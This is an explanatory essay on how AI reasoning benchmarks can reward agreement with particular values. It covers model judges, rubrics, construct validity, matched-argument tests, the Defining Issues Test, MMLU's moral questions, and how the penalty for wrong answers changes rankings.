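# Do tests of AI reasoning reward particular values?

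## How a reasoning score can also measure agreement

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, as distinct from what it aims for or prefers. Most now test language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in words. A developer or outside researcher asks the model a set of questions, scores the answers, and reports the average as a measure of an ability such as arithmetic, coding or reasoning. Companies choose models partly by these averages, and developers use similar scores to train the next model.

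Reasoning is harder to score than arithmetic because the marker often has a view about the answer. For example, a marker who favours banning cars from a city's centre may give an argument for the ban seven points out of ten and an equally good argument against it six. Psychologists use the term myside bias for people's tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably when these support their own view. A system that usually argues for the ban would then earn a higher reasoning score than one that usually argues against it, even though neither reasons better. The score therefore reflects the systems' values, meaning what they treat as good, important or worth pursuing, as well as their ability.

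### Four ways to score an answer

The most common way to score a reasoning test is with an answer key, a list of the responses that count as correct. A program checks whether the model's response matches the key. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, works this way. For essays, the test's designers may instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria (two points for answering the main objection, say), or ask human raters to mark answers or pick the better of two. Increasingly, they use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, which papers in the field call LLM-as-a-judge. These methods can overlap, because a person or a model still has to apply the rubric.

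*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, 17.1% used a model judge and 13.0% used human raters.

A scorer's views affect the score at a different stage under each method. With an answer key, they affect it once, when someone decides which response counts as correct. With a rubric, they affect it through the criteria, for instance when one requires the essay to recommend a particular policy. With a human rater or a model judge, they can affect it each time an answer is scored, without anyone having written them down.

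Developers can also use the same number in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, when they adjust the model with example answers, preferences or rewards. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes one such procedure. A small language model wrote eight arguments about a moral dilemma from a classic novel. The same model then judged every pair of arguments twice, once in each order, for a total of 56 comparisons. An algorithm turned the comparisons into a strength score for each argument, subtracted a penalty for length, and then subtracted the average score of the other seven. Training made arguments that ended up above zero more likely and those below zero less likely. Many developers do the scoring with a reward model, which learns to predict scores so that nobody has to mark each answer.

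In this experiment, the judge rewarded a style of arguing. Words such as "must" and "should" had the strongest link to reward, and their frequency rose by about one standard deviation between the model's first and second pass through the dilemmas. Each argument had to follow one of five ethical frameworks that the researchers assigned, and training did not commit the model to any of them. But the way the score is calculated does not distinguish a judge's preference for certain words from a preference for certain conclusions.

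### Reasoning quality and construct validity

Reasoning quality means how well premises, evidence and inferences support a conclusion, whatever that conclusion is, but in practice it is difficult to score reasoning independently of the conclusion. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) lists simplified definitions of the qualities of a good argument. For relevance and sufficiency, the rater asks whether the reasons, "assuming they are true", bear on the conclusion and are enough to draw it. For acceptability, the rater asks whether the reasons are believable, and for global acceptability, whether the reasons and conclusion together are believable. A rater who thinks the conclusion is false will find the whole argument less believable, and can give it a lower score while still following the instructions. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argument tasks for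 language models, links quality to persuading an audience. Agreement can affect that measure too, since an audience that already agrees needs less persuading.

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They call a quality that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two threats to it. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad and pick up "excess reliable variance" from another construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. His example of the second is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers score too low for what they know.

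Construct-irrelevant variance is reliable in that it pushes the same test-takers' marks the same way each time, whereas random error cancels out over many questions. Credit for agreement has this effect when agreement isn't part of what the test is meant to measure. Messick warned that people will often dispute whether a skill or trait is part of what a test should measure. For example, skill in communicating mathematics might count as irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers had made it part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Someone who designs a test of moral wisdom could similarly claim that marks should depend partly on the conclusion a test-taker reaches, but that claim is much harder to make for a test whose users take it to measure reasoning.

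Comparing one benchmark with others only partly guards against scores that also measure agreement. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Five reasoning tests scored by the same model will meet the first requirement partly because their scores share that model's biases.

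### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that good reasoners need not arrive at the same values. If they always did, credit for agreement would do little harm, because it would indirectly measure ability. His well-known orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant planner might want only to count grains of sand. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

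One objection is that there may be objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully grasps them will want to act on them. Bostrom replies that the thesis could still be true, because an agent could be flawless at choosing means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be intelligent. Armstrong later defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

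The reply depends on the narrow definition of intelligence. Anyone who wants to test full rationality, including moral insight, can still argue for giving marks for the right moral conclusion, but they would then have to explain which moral conclusions are right.

If a test of reasoning in the narrow sense also rewards agreement with the judge's values, the thesis means that nobody can tell from a high score alone whether the model reasons well or shares those values. A developer who sees the score rise after training cannot tell whether the model now reasons better or has moved closer to the judge's opinions. Mistaking disagreement for weak reasoning may be worse. Bostrom was concerned about systems that are very powerful but fail moral criteria, and a score that deducts points for disagreement would make such a system look weaker than it is.

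The thesis is limited as a guide to tests because it concerns only which agents are possible. It leaves open which ones present training methods produce, so ability and values may still go together in actual models. An answer also shows only a stated conclusion. The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained produced arguments for whichever framework they assigned, so its conclusions were not evidence of goals of its own.

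### A model of the mixed score

The problem fits on one line:

score = reasoning quality + *b* × agreement + error

Agreement is 1 when the answer reaches the conclusion the scorer favours and 0 otherwise. Error is random and averages zero. The conclusion effect, *b*, is the number of points that the favoured conclusion adds when reasoning quality is equal. A scorer with a *b* of zero may be harsh or erratic, but it gives no extra points for reaching a particular conclusion.

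Suppose two systems, A and B, reason equally well, and every answer from either deserves 6 points out of 10. The scorer adds a bonus of *b* points, here 1, to each answer that agrees with the scorer's own view. If 80% of A's answers and 30% of B's agree, A averages 6.8 and B averages 6.3. The gap between two systems' scores is their difference in reasoning quality plus *b* times their difference in agreement. If B's reasoning were 0.4 points better than A's, B would still score 0.1 points lower.

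A longer test makes the wrong ranking look more certain, because it reduces the standard error but leaves the false gap of 0.5 points. If the random error in each answer's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, then with 100 answers from each system the gap is about three times its standard error, which most researchers would already take for a real difference. With 10,000 answers each, it is more than thirty times the standard error.

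The same *b* can have a larger effect when the score is used as a training reward. Suppose eight answers to one question are equally good, four of them agree with the scorer, and there is no random error. If the average of the other seven scores is subtracted from each score, every agreeing answer gets +0.57 and every dissenting one gets −0.57. Quality cancels out, so training can act only on the answers' conclusions.

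The equation is a simplification. A scorer may have a large *b* on abortion and none on parking charges, or may be lenient towards weak arguments for a conclusion the scorer shares without giving strong ones a bonus. To measure *b*, a researcher needs agreeing and dissenting answers that are designed to be equal in quality. Comparing the marks of the two groups on an ordinary test won't work, because on some questions better reasoners reach the scorer's conclusion more often, and the comparison would count their skill as bias.

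### The matched-argument test

In a matched-argument test, researchers write equally good arguments for opposite conclusions, give both to the scorer, and subtract one score from the other. Quality cancels out because the arguments are equally good, and random error averages out over many pairs, so the average difference estimates *b*. The researchers don't need to know the scorer's opinions in advance, because the sign of the difference shows which conclusion the scorer favors.

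Most of the work goes into making the arguments equal. Both should answer the same question under the same marking instructions, and they should match in length, structure, strength of sources and confidence of tone. If the scorer sees an author's name, it should be the same for both. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their judge tended to give longer answers more credit before they corrected for length. When they showed it 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments in both orders, swapping the order reversed its preference in 29.9% of them. A test that always put the argument for the ban first would include this order effect in its estimate of *b*.

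In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on closely matched texts. In their simplest design, the judge sees a one-sentence claim and its negation, which may differ only by the word "not". In another, two debaters give identically structured speeches for opposite sides, and the researchers then swap the debaters' positions. The judges favoured one side in both designs.

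A claim and its negation are matched in everything but truth. If one is true and the other false, a scorer who marks the false one down may be responding to the facts. Zahraei and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and training a model on documents that either praised or criticised him. There are no facts about Anvik, so only the beliefs from training could explain why the model's marks for claims about him shifted. An easier way, for most tests, would be to state the facts in the question and have both arguments start from them.

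Someone also has to confirm that the arguments match, and choosing the wrong raters can ruin the test. Suppose researchers keep only the pairs that a panel rates as equal, and the panel shares the scorer's leaning. An argument for the side the panel disagrees with then has to be better to earn the same rating, so the estimated effect comes out near zero however large the true effect is. Researchers can lower this risk by building both arguments from one template or by asking people from each side to check them.

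### Settled, shared and contested conclusions

Some conclusions are settled, such as that 17 is a prime number or that vaccines do not cause autism. Reaching a settled conclusion is some evidence of ability, and a test of problem-solving can properly reward it. That reward is less appropriate in a test of argument quality, because a system that gives a bad argument for the right answer has shown knowledge but not much reasoning. Bean and colleagues observe that for many abilities, how a system reaches the answer matters as much as the answer itself.

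A shared conclusion rests on a widely held norm, such as that a nurse should not steal from a patient. A score that rewards this conclusion measures whether the system's answers respect the norm. Developers have good reason to measure that, but they need a separate score for it, because a system that can argue well for theft has an ability that its evaluators should know about. Comparing raters' scores will not reveal whether agreement affected them, because nearly all raters hold the norm.

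Informed people disagree on some questions, such as whether the law should allow assisted dying, because their values differ. When a reasoning test gives credit for a particular conclusion on such a question, that credit measures which side the system takes. A developer who trains a model on that credit moves it towards the side the test rewards.

Zahraei and colleagues sort their 1,263 claims along roughly these lines, into 442 items of misinformation, 348 harmful claims and 473 subjective ones. Real questions are harder to sort. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on evidence about employment and partly on a value judgment about how to weigh some workers' gains against others' losses. People also disagree about how to sort questions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their model on 709 fables and called this their only benchmark with unambiguously correct moral answers.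 But in the same paper's ethics statement, they list the use of a single reference moral for each fable among the benchmarks' "normative assumptions".

### Whether an intelligence test can be neutral

All of this assumes that a scorer can judge reasoning without bringing in values. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that value-neutral benchmarks of intelligence are neither possible nor desirable. Starting from IQ tests, they argue that intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "open-minded" or "healthy". What counts as intelligent therefore depends in part on which abilities people value. Some psychologists have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence statistically, as Spearman's *g*, the common factor behind performance on many mental tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level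 of ability, and that someone must still decide which narrower abilities to test and why the results matter.

They find that values enter machine benchmarks at three points. The first is the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE averages eight language tasks into a single score, while HELM, a later benchmark, added the detection of toxic language and openly presented its selection as a choice about what matters to society. The second is the standard of validity. IQ researchers defend their tests by showing that scores predict health, schooling and work, and those outcomes matter because people value them. The third is path dependence, in which early choices become entrenched. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, required models to match sequences, which may have helped the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to crowd out alternatives.

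This is a good argument against anyone who presents a reasoning score as free of values, because a designer who rewards clarity, consistency and evidence has chosen to value them. That choice doesn't mean the score must favour a side. A rater who values evidence gives the same mark if the same evidence supports the opposite conclusion, while a rater who favours a side changes the mark. In the equation, the first rater's preference helps to define reasoning quality, and only the second rater's goes into *b*.

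Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li distinguish epistemic values, which concern what leads to truth, from ethical and political ones. They hold that once the background choices are made, researchers should use only epistemic values to evaluate research. Their rule is about research, but it seems to apply to marking essays too.

A rubric that rewards numerical evidence applies the same standard to both sides of a debate but can still favor one. On assisted dying, an argument from the relief of suffering can cite surveys and clinical data, while an argument from the sanctity of life mostly cannot. A matched-argument test would miss this difference because its paired arguments would contain the same amount of numerical evidence. Whether numbers deserve that much weight in a definition of good reasoning is a background choice of the kind Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe, and measuring *b* will not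 settle it.

They also endorse the argument from inductive risk, which holds that ethical values should influence how much evidence people demand when mistakes would be especially harmful. A rater who followed this argument might want stronger proof for "this drug is safe" than for "this drug is not safe", and a matched-argument test would register the difference as a conclusion effect. The asymmetry may well be justified, but the test's designers should be the ones to justify it, since they can adopt it as a rule before the marking starts and publish how many points it takes off. When a rater applies it privately to whichever conclusions seem dangerous, an outsider has no good way to tell caution from dislike of the conclusion.

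## Checking the questions and answer keys

An answer key is the easiest kind of scoring to check for values, because anyone who has the questions can check it before any system takes the test. The checker has to find out which answers earn a point on each question, and whether someone could reason well and still not earn it.

### How to sort the questions

The distinction between settled, shared and contested conclusions gives a way to go through a test item by item.

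1. Write out the keyed answer as a full sentence. A key that lists only "B" hides the claim that a test-taker has to endorse, such as "A doctor should never help a patient die."
2. Ask what would end a dispute about that sentence. If a proof, a measurement or a document would, the conclusion is settled. If people would also have to agree on values, it is shared or contested.
3. Imagine a careful reasoner who knows the same facts but has different values. If that person would lose the point, the question measures values as well as reasoning.
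4. Reread the question as that person would. A word that seems neutral to the author may mean something else to them.
5. Keep the question, reword it, move it to a separate score, or drop it.

A question about a contested topic does not necessarily reward particular values. "Should the law allow assisted dying?" is contested, but "Did Kant hold that suicide violates a duty to oneself?" can be answered from Kant's books, and a reader who thinks Kant was wrong can still answer correctly. A supporter of assisted dying can also agree that "all killing is wrong" and "assisted dying is killing" together imply that assisted dying is wrong, without accepting either premise.

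Step 3 is the hardest, since reviewers have to imagine values they don't hold. It is safer to have people who hold those values answer the questions. Their objections also need checking. Creationists may score lower on a test that asks about the age of the Earth, for example, but the question is still sound because they are objecting to a fact established by measurement. A gap between two groups' scores is a reason to reread a question, but it doesn't prove that the question is flawed.

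### A scale of open-minded thinking

For about twenty years, psychologists studying biased thinking used questions that fail step 4. They were trying to measure actively open-minded thinking, a person's willingness to consider other opinions, look at evidence against their own view, and put off a conclusion until they have thought about it. Researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire in which people rate statements from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The researchers decide whether agreeing with each statement raises or lowers the score, and those decisions work like an answer key.

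*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews 25 years of work on their version of the scale. The scale predicts performance on many reasoning problems. In their group's battery of 20 subtests of rational thinking, a 30-item version correlated with every subtest and added information beyond cognitive ability for 17 of them. So a reader could easily take a low score as a sign of poor thinking.

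In 1999 Stanovich's group added nine items about revising beliefs. One item of this type is "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Another is a recommendation to disregard evidence that conflicts with established beliefs, and agreeing with it lowers a person's score. Neither item mentions religion or politics.

The word "belief" caused the problem, because each respondent has to supply an example. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that a secular person thinks of something easy to give up, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke, while a religious person thinks of their belief in God. The religious respondent is then rating a commitment that is much harder to give up. To make secular readers feel the difference, Stanovich and Toplak ask whether new information would make someone who readily agrees with the item regret voting against Donald Trump in 2020.

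Stanovich's group found the problem because other researchers' results looked too strong. The group had run more than a dozen studies and usually found correlations between −.25 and −.40. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people who are higher on one measure tend to be lower on the other.) Piazza and Landy had used a seven-item scale and found correlations between −.58 and −.70 with five measures of religiosity. Two other teams, each with an eight-item scale, had found −.61 and −.67. Stanovich's group compared the scales item by item and found that belief-revision items made up 50% to 71% of the short scales but only 24% to 30% of their own.

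Stanovich and Toplak then went back to their earlier data and found that the belief-revision items correlated more strongly with religiosity and political ideology than the other items did, but the other items predicted superstition and belief in conspiracy theories just as well. Designers of other tests could make the same comparison. If some questions separate two groups more sharply than the rest but are no better at predicting what the test should predict, their wording is the first thing to suspect.

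In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned American adults to an eight-item scale about "beliefs" or a revised one about "opinions", and kept 539 people for the analysis. Of those who read "beliefs", 43% scored at or below the midpoint, which the researchers treat as resistance to evidence, compared with 20.4% of those who read "opinions". According to Stanovich and Toplak, the change of wording cut the correlation with religious belief from −.42 to −.20. The share of the variation in scores associated with religious belief therefore fell from about 18% to 4%.

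The comparison is imperfect because Pennycook and colleagues changed more than one word, and replaced "No one can talk me out of something I know is right" with a statement that someone could change the respondent's mind. They also point out that people may be more willing to change an opinion, which can be a matter of taste, than a belief. But if everyone had become more willing by the same amount, all the scores would have risen together and the correlation would not have changed. An earlier experiment by Stanovich and Toplak also found that the word "belief" affected highly religious respondents differently.

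Stanovich and Toplak put the real correlation with religiosity at −.20 to −.30. They worry that researchers who found −.65 or −.70 might have corrected it for measurement error, got a figure close to −1.0, and told the public that being very religious is practically the same as being closed-minded. This worry seems a little overstated. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Pennycook and colleagues report reliabilities of .72 for their original scale and .95 for their measure of religious belief, so −.67 would become about −.81, which would still have been badly misleading.

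Some items that the group borrowed from a personality inventory had plainer faults. One required respondents to reject looking to religious authorities for moral decisions in order to score as open, but no item asked about relying on secular authorities such as a university bioethicist. Another gave credit for agreeing that other societies' ideas of right and wrong "may be right for them", a moral relativist view that many careful reasoners reject. Both items fail step 3, and the group dropped them from later versions.

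Stanovich and Toplak admit that the belief items lasted so long because everyone who wrote them was secular, and that they would have noticed the problem sooner if the correlations had gone the other way. They think a more intellectually diverse laboratory might have stopped using the items years earlier. Their current 13-item scale mostly replaces "belief" with "opinion" or "something I think".

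Rewording has not removed every group difference. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak found that scores on the 13-item scale of open-minded thinking correlated .36 with liberal ideology. To test whether the scale just measures liberalism, they compared it with two measures of authoritarianism. Liberals tended to score higher on left-wing authoritarianism (correlations of about .30), so a scale that measured only liberalism should also have correlated positively with it. Scores on the scale instead correlated −.20 with left-wing authoritarianism and −.47 with right-wing authoritarianism. This is good evidence that the scale measures something besides liberalism, but part of the .36 may still come from wording that suits liberals.

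A high score on the scale does not guarantee fairness either. Although the scale predicts many other things, Stanovich and Toplak report that it does not predict who avoids myside bias.

### The Defining Issues Test

Rewording could fix the open-minded thinking scale because its designers never meant to measure religion. The Defining Issues Test (DIT) is harder to fix because the disputed value is part of what its designers set out to measure. The test is based on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages, which he grouped into three levels. People reason mainly from personal interests at the preconventional level, from norms and laws at the conventional level, and from principles they can use to judge the laws at the postconventional level.

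Kohlberg interviewed people about moral dilemmas and scored their explanations. In the 1970s the psychologist James Rest developed a multiple-choice alternative. In its best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz could save his dying wife by stealing a drug from its inventor. Respondents say what Heinz should do, then rate and rank 12 considerations by their importance to the decision. The original main score, the P score, depends on how highly they rank postconventional considerations, such as due process and basic rights, and not on whether they think Heinz should steal the drug. In this respect Rest's design is better than many benchmarks.

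The ranking of the reasons can still favor particular values. The keyed answer is roughly that shared ideals that are open to debate are a better basis for moral decisions than established norms or personal interests. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues openly accept this in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999), and hold that higher scores are philosophically better. Kohlberg had tied his top stage to one philosopher, John Rawls, who derived principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Rest and colleagues loosened the definition so that nearly all modern moral philosophers, left-wing or right-wing, count as postconventional. But they exclude fundamentalist and orthodox religious ethics that base duty on God's will. A careful theologian in such a tradition would lose points at step 3, however good her arguments were.

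The choice of experts raises a similar worry. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, professionals in political science and philosophy got the highest P scores early in the test's development, and Rest used them to anchor the upper end of the scale. They may have scored high because they know a great deal about moral and political argument, or because they had more values in common than the public does, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

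The best-known objection, made by the psychologist Emler and his colleagues in 1983, is that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing" (quoted in Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999, *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*). In their view, conventional and postconventional adults differ in ideology rather than in how far they have developed.

If Emler is right, a conservative should be able to score higher by answering as a liberal would. Under a strict developmental theory, this should not work, because people cannot reason at a level they have yet to reach. *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* describes a test of this kind, in which 75 politically active students and graduates completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own political perspective and from a contrasting one. The study's conclusion favours Emler. In *What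 does the DIT measure?*, a reply to later work by Emler's group, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) agree that people can shift their DIT scores by approaching the test differently, but argue that this is not direct evidence about the test's validity.

The reply is only partly convincing. Failing a mathematics test on purpose doesn't discredit the test, but nobody can pass one by pretending to be a mathematician, so a score that rises under pretence needs more explaining than one that falls. A defender of the DIT could answer that the conservatives already understood the postconventional considerations and chose to rank them lower. This may well be true, but then the score measures preference at least as much as ability.

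Narvaez and colleagues surveyed two churches in the same Minnesota neighbourhood, one liberal and one conservative, and kept 96 complete sets of answers. They combined DIT scores with measures of religious ideology and political identity to predict members' opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and the rights of gay people. The combination predicted these opinions very well, with a multiple correlation of .79, and the researchers conclude that moral judgment and ideology each contribute separately.

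The weak point is the measure of political identity, a single question with five possible answers from liberal to conservative. The opinion questionnaire drew its 30 controversial items from those that had best separated a civil-liberties group from people who supported such liberties selectively. The DIT could have improved the prediction by picking up liberal attitudes that the one coarse question missed.

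Estimates of the link between DIT scores and politics vary widely. Narvaez and colleagues mention 37 statistically significant associations with liberal attitudes, mostly correlations of .40 to .60. Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, combined 14 studies with 12,814 participants and found an average correlation of −0.07 with political orientation. Most of those studies used higher numbers for more conservative views. The average correlation with academic ability was +0.24, across 18 studies with 6,992 participants. On these figures, political orientation is associated with about 0.5% of the variation in scores, and academic ability with about 6%.

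Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. A list of significant associations leaves out studies that found no significant association, which makes the typical correlation look larger. However, most of the studies that Corcoran and colleagues combined asked people to place themselves on a single left-right scale, which may miss attitudes to authority and rights that matter more to DIT scores. The results also varied widely between studies, and most participants were North American.

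Corcoran and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.00 with religiosity. This may not show that the test is free of religious bias, because the 15 studies behind the average measured very different things, from Bible knowledge to attendance at services, and some of the scales ran in opposite directions. On the DIT's own index of religious orthodoxy, which three of the studies used, a lower number meant a more religious person. Unless the analysts reversed such scales before averaging, real associations could have cancelled each other out.

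*Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability* (Sanders et al., 1995) argued that the DIT is just another way of measuring verbal ability, and reported that gifted young people outscored college freshmen who were four or five years older. A test of reasoning should have some connection with ability, but the figure for academic ability, +0.24, is too small for the two to be the same thing.

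A correlation between scores and politics can't show by itself whether the test is biased. Conservatives might really use postconventional reasoning less, or the items might be harder for them to endorse even when they reason equally well. To distinguish these explanations, researchers look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from two groups have the same ability but respond differently to an item. In *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, Han (2023) looked for it in a short version of the DIT, using more than 1,400 students at a public university in the southern United States. Each of the test's 24 items offers three reasons, one of which is postconventional. The P score is the percentage of items on which the student picks the postconventional reason.

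Han compared students by gender, political affiliation, and religious group, including Catholics and evangelical Protestants. Some items showed statistically significant differences, but all were too small to matter in practice by the usual thresholds. The test's overall structure was also consistent across the groups. The students all attended one university and reported their own affiliations, and Han recommends repeating the work with the full DIT and in other countries.

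Han's results are good evidence against the claim that particular items are unfair to conservatives, but they don't resolve an objection to the scoring as a whole. The analysis estimates each student's ability from the same 24 items, and every item gives its point for the postconventional reason. If all the items favoured one outlook equally, that bias would become part of the estimated ability, and no single item would stand out. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 completed tests, has a similar limit. It found that the data fit Kohlberg's order of stages well, which supports the order, but whether the last stage is also the best reasoning is a philosophical question.

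The fairest reading is probably that the DIT measures how much people favour a certain kind of moral consideration, and that education and ability have some influence on this preference. Anyone who also claims that a high score shows better reasoning needs Rest and colleagues' philosophical argument, and has to defend it against people who ground morality in religion.

Researchers now score language models by the same stages. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023), Tanmay and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had a postconventional score similar to a typical graduate student's. GPT-4 therefore ranked moral considerations much as graduate students do. If a developer trained a model to give more weight to scripture or existing law, its score would drop even if it argued as well as before.

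### Moral and cultural questions in AI benchmarks

General AI benchmarks also contain moral questions. Answers to these questions count toward a model's overall average but aren't shown separately in it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from algebra to law. For several years MMLU was the standard measure of a model's general knowledge. Two of its subjects, "moral disputes" and "moral scenarios", are about ethics.

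The questions on moral disputes are mostly about what particular philosophers have argued on subjects such as abortion or the treatment of animals. The answers to these questions can be checked against the philosophers' texts, so someone who disagrees with a philosopher can still answer correctly.

Moral scenarios are less straightforward. Each of the 895 questions gives two very short first-person stories, and the model has to say in which of them, if either, the narrator does something clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". That phrase makes the question about what most Americans thought in 2020, so a careful reasoner who rejects those standards can still report them. Without it, the key would require agreement with a set of shared norms. The phrase is a simple and effective fix, but a model may ignore it and answer from the moral views it picked up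 in training, in which case it gains points if those views are American. A researcher could check by repeating the stories with another country or year in the phrase. If the model's answers never change, even where the standards differ, it is probably not using the phrase.

These questions make up 6.4% of the test. If two models are equally good at everything else but one scores 20 points higher on moral scenarios, its overall score will be about 1.3 points higher, enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked models. If the evaluator weights the 57 subjects equally, the difference shrinks to about 0.35 points. Each question pairs two stories, so a model that agrees with the key on 90% of individual stories will get only about 81% of the questions right if its misses are independent. The score therefore makes the model's moral views look further from the key than they are.

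Cultural assumptions are much more common in MMLU than moral ones. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh and colleagues had reviewers check a sample of 2,850 questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Most such questions have settled answers, and a monarchist who has studied American law can correctly answer a question about the American constitution. The slant comes from the choice of tasks, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li list as one of the points where values enter a benchmark. Rewording the questions would not help, but the designers could add questions about other regions or state that the score partly measures knowledge of the West.

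The best models came close to the top score on MMLU, and evaluators moved on to harder tests. The company Artificial Analysis combines several of these into its Intelligence Index. Version 4.0, released in January 2026 and since replaced, used ten evaluations that covered office work, coding, research-level physics, long documents and factual knowledge, among other things. None tested moral judgment, the most obvious place for contested values. Such values could still affect the scores because one of the ten used a model judge to compare pieces of professional work. Benchmarks that do test moral reasoning, such as MoReBench, increasingly use rubrics instead of an answer key with a single verdict.

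Proofs and computer programs pass the sorting procedure most easily. A proof checker such as Lean accepts any valid chain of steps from the stated assumptions, including one that most mathematicians would find ugly. Its verdict doesn't depend on what the prover values or which result the checker's programmers hoped for. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they can do that before anyone attempts a proof.

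Program tests are nearly as good, as long as they check only what the instructions specify. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, originally fell short of this. When OpenAI had programmers review a sample of its tasks in 2024, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. A test might require an exact error message that isn't in the instructions. A careful programmer who preferred different wording would then lose the point. This repeats step 3, with a preference about error messages instead of a moral value.

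### The price of a wrong answer

Even when every keyed answer is a settled fact, the scoring rule can contain a value judgment. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away *c* points for a wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". A test-taker who has probability *p* of being right can expect to gain

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points by answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, it always pays to guess. With *c* = 1 it pays when the test-taker is more than 50% sure, and with *c* = 3 when they are more than 75% sure. The number *c* expresses how bad the designer thinks an error is compared with saying nothing, and no fact about the questions settles what it should be.

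The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of being right on the same 60 of 100 questions and a 60% chance on the other 40. The bold model answers everything and, on average, gets 78 right and 22 wrong. The cautious model answers only the first 60 and, on average, gets 54 right and 6 wrong, leaving 40 blank.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Bold model's score | Cautious model's score |
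|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 78 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 56 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 12 | 36 |

The order changes at *c* = 1.5, where the required confidence is exactly 60%. A developer who looked only at the top row might conclude that the cautious model is much less capable, although the two models differ only in how readily they answer when unsure.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, uses *c* = 1 for its main index, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. The bold model would score higher on the main index, by 56 to 48, but its hallucination rate would be 100%, compared with 13% (6 out of 46) for the cautious model.

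A penalty of this kind reflects a value judgment, but it doesn't favor any conclusion, since every wrong answer loses the same number of points. Its size still matters to people who use the scores. A 50% confidence threshold may be too strict for a pub quiz and is far too lax for drug doses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the question, so that a model can use it when deciding whether to answer. Evaluators can also publish the numbers of right, wrong and blank answers separately. A hospital could then calculate the scores with *c* = 9, which requires 90% confidence, and a quiz company could remove the penalty by setting *c* to zero.

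## Writing rubrics that do not favour one conclusion

Open-ended questions have too many good answers for an answer key, so evaluators usually score responses with a rubric. Whoever writes the rubric must decide what a good answer mentions, how much each point is worth, and whether the answer must reach a particular conclusion. Anyone can check these decisions before a system takes the test, as with an answer key. But a slant is harder to spot in a rubric, because it can come from the balance of twenty criteria that each look reasonable on their own.

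*MoReBench* (2025) is a large attempt to score moral reasoning in this way. Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral dilemmas with more than one defensible answer, because they wanted to score how a model reasons rather than what it decides. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for these dilemmas.

### From criteria to a score

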